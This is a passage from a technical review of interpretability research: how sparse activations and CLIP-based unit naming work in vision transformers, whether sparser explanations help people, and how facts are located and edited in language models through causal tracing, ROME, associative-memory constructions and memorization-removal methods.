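Panousis and Chatzis applied the first two steps to image classifiers in *DISCOVER*. They took the design of DeiT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 5 million parameters, and replaced the activation function in its feed-forward layers with blocks that each draw one winner at random. They then trained the network from scratch on ImageNet.

| Block size | Active share | ImageNet accuracy |
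|---|---|---|
| No competition | varies | 72.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 72.5% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 71.7% |
| 16 | 6.2% | 71.1% |
| 24 | 4.2% | 70.5% |

Even with blocks of 24, accuracy fell by less than two points. A ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes lost more with blocks of only 8, falling from 52.25 to 49.5 percent. The figures for DeiT-Tiny don't isolate the effect of competition, because Panousis and Chatzis turned off several random image distortions that normally help train this network but hurt the competing versions.

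For a picture of a white dog, 757 of the 768 hidden units in the last feed-forward layer were active in the ordinary network, compared with 48 in the network with blocks of 16. That leaves far fewer units to inspect, but the way of counting exaggerates the reduction.

The ordinary network uses the activation function GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A ReLU would output zero for z = −3, but GELU outputs about −0.004, so that unit counts as active. The lowest value GELU can produce is −0.17. The seventh-strongest unit listed for the dog picture has an activation of 0.71, so the other 750 active units all have activations between −0.17 and 0.71.

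A fairer comparison would use a network whose inactive units output exactly zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) replaced GELU with ReLU in a larger vision transformer to count its active units, and the change barely affected accuracy. On average, 6.3 percent of the hidden units were non-zero, almost exactly the share that blocks of 16 allow. DeiT-Tiny might have a larger share with ReLU, since Li and colleagues found that smaller transformers are less sparse and that the last few layers are denser than the middle ones. Still, much of the difference between 757 and 48 probably comes from GELU.

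A whole decision involves more than 48 units. To classify an image, *DISCOVER* averages the outputs of four random draws, which could involve up to 192 different units in this layer. The network also has eleven other feed-forward layers.

### Where the names come from

Network Dissection, the method described in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), names a unit by comparing where it is active with image regions that people have labelled. Panousis and Chatzis use a later version that uses CLIP instead of labelled regions. CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures that scores how well any text fits any picture.

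The method names a unit by recording its activations on a set of probe images and finding the text whose CLIP scores on those images follow the most similar pattern. Suppose the probe images show a white dog, a black dog and an egret, and a unit's activations on them are 4, 0 and 3. CLIP scores the word "dog" at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10 for these images, and "white" at 0.25, 0.10 and 0.25. The cosine similarity with the unit's activations is 0.69 for "dog" and 0.95 for "white", so the method names the unit "white". If "white" weren't on the list of possible names, the method would name the unit "dog", because it always picks the closest match available, even a poor one.

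Competition doesn't clearly improve these names. Panousis and Chatzis tested the method on the output units, where the correct name is the class. They report that the share of correctly named units, averaged over four sets of probe images, rose from 78.00 percent without competition to 78.30 percent with blocks of 16. But their four individual results for blocks of 16 (50.8, 67.4, 95.3 and 95.5 percent) average 77.25 percent, which would be a drop. Either way, the difference is tiny. Output units don't compete with each other, so the test provides little evidence about the names of the hidden units that do.

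A hidden unit's name can depend on how the method compares the two patterns. In another example from *DISCOVER*, the most active unit is named "Belgian Malinois", a dog breed, under one similarity measure and "ferret" under two others. The name can also depend on the probe images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) named 123 units of a scene classifier using two image collections, and 60 of the units got very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

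A single name may not fit some units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores how similar a unit's most activating images are. When people were asked which of two sets of images was more alike, they agreed with the score 79 percent of the time, so a low score is a reason to doubt a unit's name.

People's confidence is a poorer guide. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed participants examples of what activates a feature, then asked them either to click where it would be active in a new image or to describe it. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of six vision transformers in the study, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least on what they were. Features active in a small part of the image tended to be easier to understand.

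A unit can also be named without finding images that activate it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision model a blank white image, artificially turns on one feature, and has a connected language model describe the image. The description then reflects the feature's effect on the model, whereas images that activate a feature can also share properties unrelated to it.

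### The white dog

These are the names of the seven most active units for the picture of the white dog in *DISCOVER*:

| Ordinary network | Activation | Blocks of 16 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White fur under tail | 3.06 | Fluffy, white appearance | 11.6 |
| Red or orange beak and legs | 2.53 | Large, fluffy white dog | 9.89 |
| White plumage | 2.19 | Large, fluffy white dog | 7.71 |
| Black coat, tan markings | 2.14 | Egret | 7.37 |
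| Large, fluffy white dog | 1.46 | White or cream coat | 7.07 |
| Reddish-brown fur | 1.03 | Blue or gray body | 6.87 |
| Shaggy gray coat | 0.71 | White plumage | 5.96 |

The list for blocks of 16 fits the picture better, but three of its seven names don't describe a dog like this one. "Bandage" and "egg-laying mammal" are also among the 48 winners, though with low activations. With blocks of 8, the second most active unit is "a cucumber plant". This is only one picture, so the improvement may not hold for others.

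The egret unit might respond to anything white, in which case its name is wrong. Or the network might have found something like an egret in the picture and counted it as evidence for or against its answer. A list of names and activations can't show which of these happened, just as counting how often a unit wins in *DecisiveNets* doesn't show how it affects the answer.

Panousis and Chatzis rank the units by activation but don't calculate their contributions or switch any of them off. Calculating the contributions would be fairly easy in the last feed-forward layer, where, apart from normalization, a unit's contribution to a class is its activation times the dot product of its value vector and the class's weights. Without that calculation, their ranking shows only which units responded most strongly, and any of those units could have pushed the network towards a different class.

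### Whether sparser explanations help people

No controlled study seems to have tested whether converting a network into an associative memory helps people understand it better. In the closest study, *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) made only the final layer sparse. They froze the rest of a trained ResNet-50 and fitted a new final layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. On ImageNet, each class can then depend on 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048, but accuracy fell from 74.03 to 72.24 percent.

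Participants saw five randomly chosen features that the final layer used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. They then picked which of three images they thought the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 percent with the original one. Random guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

Hiding the class was a good precaution because, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out, people can often make up for a poor explanation of an image classifier by using their own intuition about the images. The five features cover much more of the sparse layer's decision than of the original layer's, so part of the sparse layer's advantage comes from leaving less out. That helps if people can only look at a few features, but it doesn't mean that each feature is easier to understand, since both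 layers use the same set of features.

Wong and colleagues also used the sparse layer to find errors. For over 30 percent of the network's mistakes on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Participants judged that a visualization of the top feature for the wrong class matched the image 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent for a random feature. So they could recognize what had misled the network, although the researchers had picked out the feature for them.

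The original network also had one of these errors. The sparse layer of a classifier for toxic comments treated words for religions and other identities as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to comments it had correctly marked as toxic changed its answer 74.4 percent of the time. The original network classified 62.2 percent of the altered comments as harmless, though the problem had not been obvious from its own final layer.

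Shortening an explanation further may help much less. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 people explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images instead. Participants marked the concepts they saw in a new image, and the explanation turned their marks into a prediction of which of four classes the network would choose.

| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Correct predictions | Time per image |
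|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Participants recognized more concepts when there were fewer of them, but the predictions hardly improved. Most preferred between 8 and 32 concepts, so even the 48 winners from a single layer of DeiT-Tiny would probably be too many. The irrelevant names among them could also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people trained with uninformative explanations predicted a classifier's answers less well than people trained with no explanations.

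Being able to predict a model's output also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants, using simple models instead of deep networks. People predicted a model's output better when they could see how it worked and it had few input features. But seeing how a model worked made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

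More recent work on finding errors with sparse features is still at the pilot stage. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five doctoral students a tool that ranks features by how often a news classifier is wrong when they are active. The students found the ranking helpful, but there was no comparison group. The tool showed only short snippets of text, so for some features with high error rates, the students couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Most of them also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, which the tool didn't offer.

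## Testing where a fact is kept

Switching off a unit can show that an answer depends on it, but not that the unit holds the fact behind the answer. For example, switching off a unit that helps a language model process the name "Paris" could change how the model completes "Paris is the capital of", even if the unit holds no information about France. Claims about where a model keeps a fact come in three strengths, and each needs different evidence.

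| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The unit is active when the model uses the fact | Recordings on prompts that use the fact and on similar prompts that don't |
| Changing the unit changes the answer | An intervention on the unit, compared with the same intervention on other units |
| The unit holds the fact and nothing else does | Removing the unit erases the fact in every wording but spares other facts about the same subject, and no other part of the model can supply the answer |

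### Networks built to hold known facts

These claims are easiest to tell apart in a network whose designers chose the weights. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) construct a feed-forward layer that stores facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Alice, lives in, New York). Given the sum of the vectors for any two parts of a triplet, the layer returns the third.

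Every vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so the dot product of two vectors is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The activation function squares the match between the input and each key. Every pair of a subject and an answer gets three hidden units:

| Unit returns | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Subject + every relation that links the pair | Answer |
| The relation | Subject + answer | Every relation that links the pair |
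| The subject | Answer + every relation that links the pair | Subject |

Suppose the input is "Alice" plus "lives in". The answer unit for Alice and New York matches both parts, so its activation is 2² = 4. Every other unit matches at most one part and has an activation of 1 or 0. New York scores 4. Chicago scores 2, with 1 from the answer unit for Alice and Chicago and 1 from the answer unit for Bob, who lives in Chicago.

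For |S| subjects and |A| answers, the layer has 3·|S|·|A| hidden units, however many relations there are. With 1,000 subjects and 100 answers, that is 300,000. The proof assumes equal numbers of subjects and answers, and relations that give every subject a different answer. If subjects share answers, the right answer scores 3 plus the number of subjects who share it, while any other answer scores 1 plus the number of subjects who have that answer. If Alice lives in New York, a city with two more residents than New York would tie with it when the question is about Alice.

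With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, which fits the assumption, the layer has three million units. The question about Alice activates 3,999 of them, but only one changes the answer when removed on its own. Removing it lowers New York's score from 4 to 0, so the answer becomes wrong.

Even this unit doesn't satisfy the third claim. Without it, the layer can still return "Alice" when given "lives in" and "New York", because a different unit stores the fact in that direction. And if Alice also works in New York, the same answer unit holds both facts, so removing it erases both.

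### Compact stores have no separate place for each fact

A layer this easy to read takes up an enormous amount of space. With ten relations, the three million units need about 12 billion weights to store 10,000 facts, though nearly all the weights are zero. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show that random vectors allow much more compact stores. Their simplest memory is a single table of weights,

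W = Σ u eᵀ,

where e is the vector for a cue, u is the vector for its answer, and the sum runs over all N stored pairs. For each cue, the memory picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with We.

The right answer gets a score of about 1. Two random vectors with d entries have a dot product of about 1/√d, so each of the other pairs adds interference of about 1/d, and with N pairs the total is about √N/d. With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the interference is about 0.1. A table of a million weights can therefore hold 10,000 pairs, whereas vectors at right angles would limit it to 1,000.

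Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of pairs, N, can grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, d², provided that no two cues share an answer. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives their condition as d² being much larger than N(log N)⁴, so the proof covers 10,000 pairs only when there are far more than 72 million weights. Their trained memories needed far fewer, with d² growing in proportion to N log N.

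Nearly every weight in such a table is a sum over all the pairs, as in a Hopfield network. So even though we know exactly what the table stores, we can't identify weights that hold only one pair.

A transformer can also store the same facts in different parts. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in a synthetic recall task if it has either enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights. Two models could therefore give identical answers while one stores the facts in attention and the other in the feed-forward layer, so we can't determine where each one stores them by testing only its answers.

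### Swapping the whole store

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct a feed-forward layer closer to those in current language models. (MLP is another name for a feed-forward layer, and a Hebbian memory is a sum of key-value products like W above.) Two tables of random weights, A and G, turn each cue k into a new key,

φ(k) = Ak ⊙ Gk,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The output table then stores Σ v φ(k)ᵀ, with v as the answer's vector. The dot product of two new keys is approximately the square of the original dot product, so an overlap of 0.1 between two cues becomes about 0.01.

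This layer stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F. Picking one of F answers takes log F bits, so no layer with a fixed number of bits per parameter can do better by more than a constant factor. However, the result counts real-valued parameters, and limited precision adds another logarithmic factor to the total number of bits.

The layer also has to work inside a transformer, where attention supplies a noisy version of the cue. Garcia and colleagues therefore study the margin, the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A layer with a tiny positive margin answers every exact cue correctly but can fail on noisy ones. In their tests, transformers could use a layer reliably only when its margin was clearly above zero.

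To store facts, the best of these constructed layers still need about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as layers trained by gradient descent. Trained layers may therefore store facts differently.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory over a set of example inputs. The stored values are the layer's own outputs for those inputs, and almost any sufficiently varied set works. Like the key-value formula of Geva and colleagues, this rewriting doesn't show which facts the layer learned in training.

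Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text about books and their authors, using a frozen feed-forward layer that already stored the facts. To edit some of the facts, they built a new layer from the revised list and swapped it in, leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged. Their score combines success on edited facts, unedited facts and rewordings. With 10 percent of the facts changed, swapping the layer scored 0.999, while the best existing editing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. Perplexity on the rest of the text rose by only 2 percent.

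This result used layers trained by gradient descent rather than built by the construction. In a separate test, constructed layers scored above 0.98, and the strongest alternative scored 0.847.

The swap worked because the researchers had put all the facts in one layer and had a complete list of them. Their analysis and experiments cover only single-layer transformers. In a pretrained language model, many layers contribute to an answer, nobody has a complete list of the facts, and a replacement layer would also have to do everything else the old one did.

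### Tracing a fact through a trained model

In a trained model, researchers have to look for the store first. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
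3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded states and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

The results are averages over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the hidden state after a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss.

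Restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring a single layer's output generally had almost no effect, so each of these figures comes from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once. Tracing can therefore identify a range of layers at best.

A restored state may also bring back only the identity of the subject, which later layers then use to look up the fact. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. Early states then lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept most of theirs. This is good evidence that the early states' effect depends on the feed-forward layers in between, though the experiment changes activations and doesn't identify the weights that hold the fact.

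### Writing one association into a layer

Meng and colleagues then tested the weights with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the whole list of hidden activations as one key, k, and the layer's output as its value, v, whereas Geva and colleagues had treated each hidden unit as having its own key. Under ROME's view, the output table W acts as a linear associative memory, with Wk ≈ v for every stored pair.

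Put all the old keys side by side in a table K and their values in V. ROME assumes that training chose W to minimize the squared error ‖WK − V‖², which requires

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The edit should add a new pair (k\*, v\*) exactly while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. The new table Ŵ must therefore minimize the same error subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. With a Lagrange multiplier Λ for this constraint, the condition for the minimum becomes

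ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and so

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Inserting this into the constraint gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The change is one column times one row, which is what "rank one" means.

For example, a layer might have two hidden units, one output and weights W = (1,1). Its old keys are (2,0) and (0,1), with outputs 2 and 1, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We want the key (1,1), which now gives 2, to give 7. Here C⁻¹k\* = (0.25,1), so Λ = 5/1.25 = 4 and the new weights are (2,5). The new key now gives 7, but the old outputs have changed from 2 and 1 to 4 and 5, a total squared error of 20. Adding 2.5 to both weights would also give 7, but with an error of 31.25 on the old pairs. ROME's update minimizes this error, but the error can still be large when the new key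 overlaps the old ones this much.

Nobody has the complete list of old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. To compute k\*, they place the subject after each of 50 short random openings and average the hidden activations at the subject's last token. To find v\*, they search for an output vector that makes the rest of the model give the new answer without changing how it completes prompts such as "Space Needle is a".

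Researchers tested edits that replaced facts in GPT-2 XL with false statements. After the edit, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 100.0 percent of the edited prompts and 96.4 percent of rewordings. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more likely 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also changed the answer to every edited prompt, but only 40.4 percent of the similar subjects kept the right answer.

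These edits work in one direction, as in the network of Huang and colleagues. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change which famous landmark it names for Seattle.

ROME's results are strong evidence for the second claim, that a middle layer can control the answer. They are weaker evidence that the original fact was in that layer, because the search for v\* looks for any output that leads the later layers to produce a different answer. Suppose five layers each add 1 to Seattle's lead over Paris. If an edit makes a sixth layer add 6 to Paris's score, the answer changes to Paris, but the five original contributions are still there.

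### Whether tracing finds the right layer to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They edited each fact at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. They measured success as a share of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability:

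(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit.

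One weakness of this test is that almost every edit succeeded. Average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the apparent importance of the choice of layer may come from failed edits at the last one.

Other experiments in the paper are less open to this objection. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model answer correctly despite a noisy subject, using four editing methods. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in the noisy-subject task, which is the most similar to tracing.

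Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see some value in tracing because it helped show that the last token of the subject matters. But they argue that tracing and editing address different questions, so a successful edit may add no evidence about where the fact was stored.

The average results that Meng and colleagues reported are compatible with this finding. Their edits generalized best at the middle layers and the last token of the subject, where tracing effects were also strongest on average. An average can identify a good default layer for editing without predicting the best layer for a particular fact. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) has the same limitation. It averaged traces over 100 prompts in a two-layer toy model and edited the first layer because it had the larger effect.

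Hase and colleagues' main finding was that edits succeeded even at layers where tracing showed little. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a page from the research group of one of ROME's creators, instead describes the criticism as being that recalling a fact involves many parameters and layers, so a local edit can miss part of it. That may also be true.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) also found that models draw on several sources to recall a fact. For prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", the contributions of several independent mechanisms add up to the right answer. Removing one mechanism may therefore have little effect, just as swapping codes in a single layer had little effect in the test by Tamkin and colleagues.

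An inserted fact can be easier to locate than an original one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's changes to identify the edited layer. Because the method relies on detecting these changes, it can't find facts that the model learned in training.

### Looking for facts in individual neurons

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the lookup to five feed-forward layers. Given the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, these layers still identify the sport with 86 percent accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

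The lookup has to combine a person's first and last names. A model that stores the fact that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball shouldn't output "basketball" for anyone named Michael Duncan. In the simplest explanation, individual neurons each detect one pair of names and output all the facts the model stores about that person. For example, a neuron computing ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) outputs 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise.

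The researchers tested three predictions of this explanation, and all of them failed:

- The five layers should work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The researchers tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, switching off one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact said almost nothing about its effect on another, except for two facts that were both years.
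- The neurons that feed directly into the answer should combine the names themselves. The test adds a neuron's activation for both names to its activation for neither, then subtracts its activations for each name alone. The result is 1 for a neuron that detects the pair and 0 for one that only adds up evidence. In the median neuron, only about 23 percent of this effect came from its own activation function, so earlier layers had done much of the combining.

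The researchers also considered a two-stage explanation, in which early layers turn each full name into a nearly random code and later layers look it up. This resembles the recoding that associative memories need for real data. But a simple classifier could extract some information about the sport from the early layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, which rules out a strict division into coding and lookup. A looser version may be correct, but they found it very hard to test.

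One neuron was much more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the right answer from about 85 to 75 percent. Setting the neuron to zero reduced the probability further, to about 57 percent. The first two claims therefore hold for this neuron, but the third does not, because most of the information survives without it. The neuron was also active on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

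The researchers concluded that this kind of recall is probably a large lookup table with little internal structure. Knowing that George Brett plays baseball doesn't help anyone work out that Tim Duncan plays basketball, so there is no reason for training to create meaningful steps between a name and a sport. In a later post on what kinds of explanation are possible for pure memorization, the Google DeepMind team recommends studying the vector that comes out of the lookup, from which a simple classifier can read the sport, and leaving the lookup itself as a black box.

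These layers could still be an associative memory despite the failure. The dense tables of Nichani and colleagues are associative memories, and their individual weights are just as hard to interpret. The failure is also only one case. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, far more than the 1,500 facts in the study, and facts with more structure might leave more to find in the weights.

### Removing memorized text

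Recent work on memorization looks for directions in the space of all weights instead of particular neurons. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one of 1,000 training examples and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.1. A second direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has a higher average, even though the first matters more for its single example.

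Goodfire associates low average curvature with memorized content and other rarely used patterns, and higher curvature with mechanisms that many inputs share. Its researchers use this difference to edit the weights and suppress memorization. They can target memorized content as a group without first finding each passage, but the method doesn't identify a separate location for each passage.

The edit can also damage other abilities. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes an example of a school mathematics problem that the edited model reasons through correctly but gets wrong in the final calculation. According to the quoted explanation, the model's lower scores come largely from arithmetic errors like this one. Removing what looked like memorized content also removed something the model needed for arithmetic, perhaps because it had memorized some of its sums. Kellogg expects that a small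 model trained from scratch wouldn't depend on such shortcuts, but offers no test of this.
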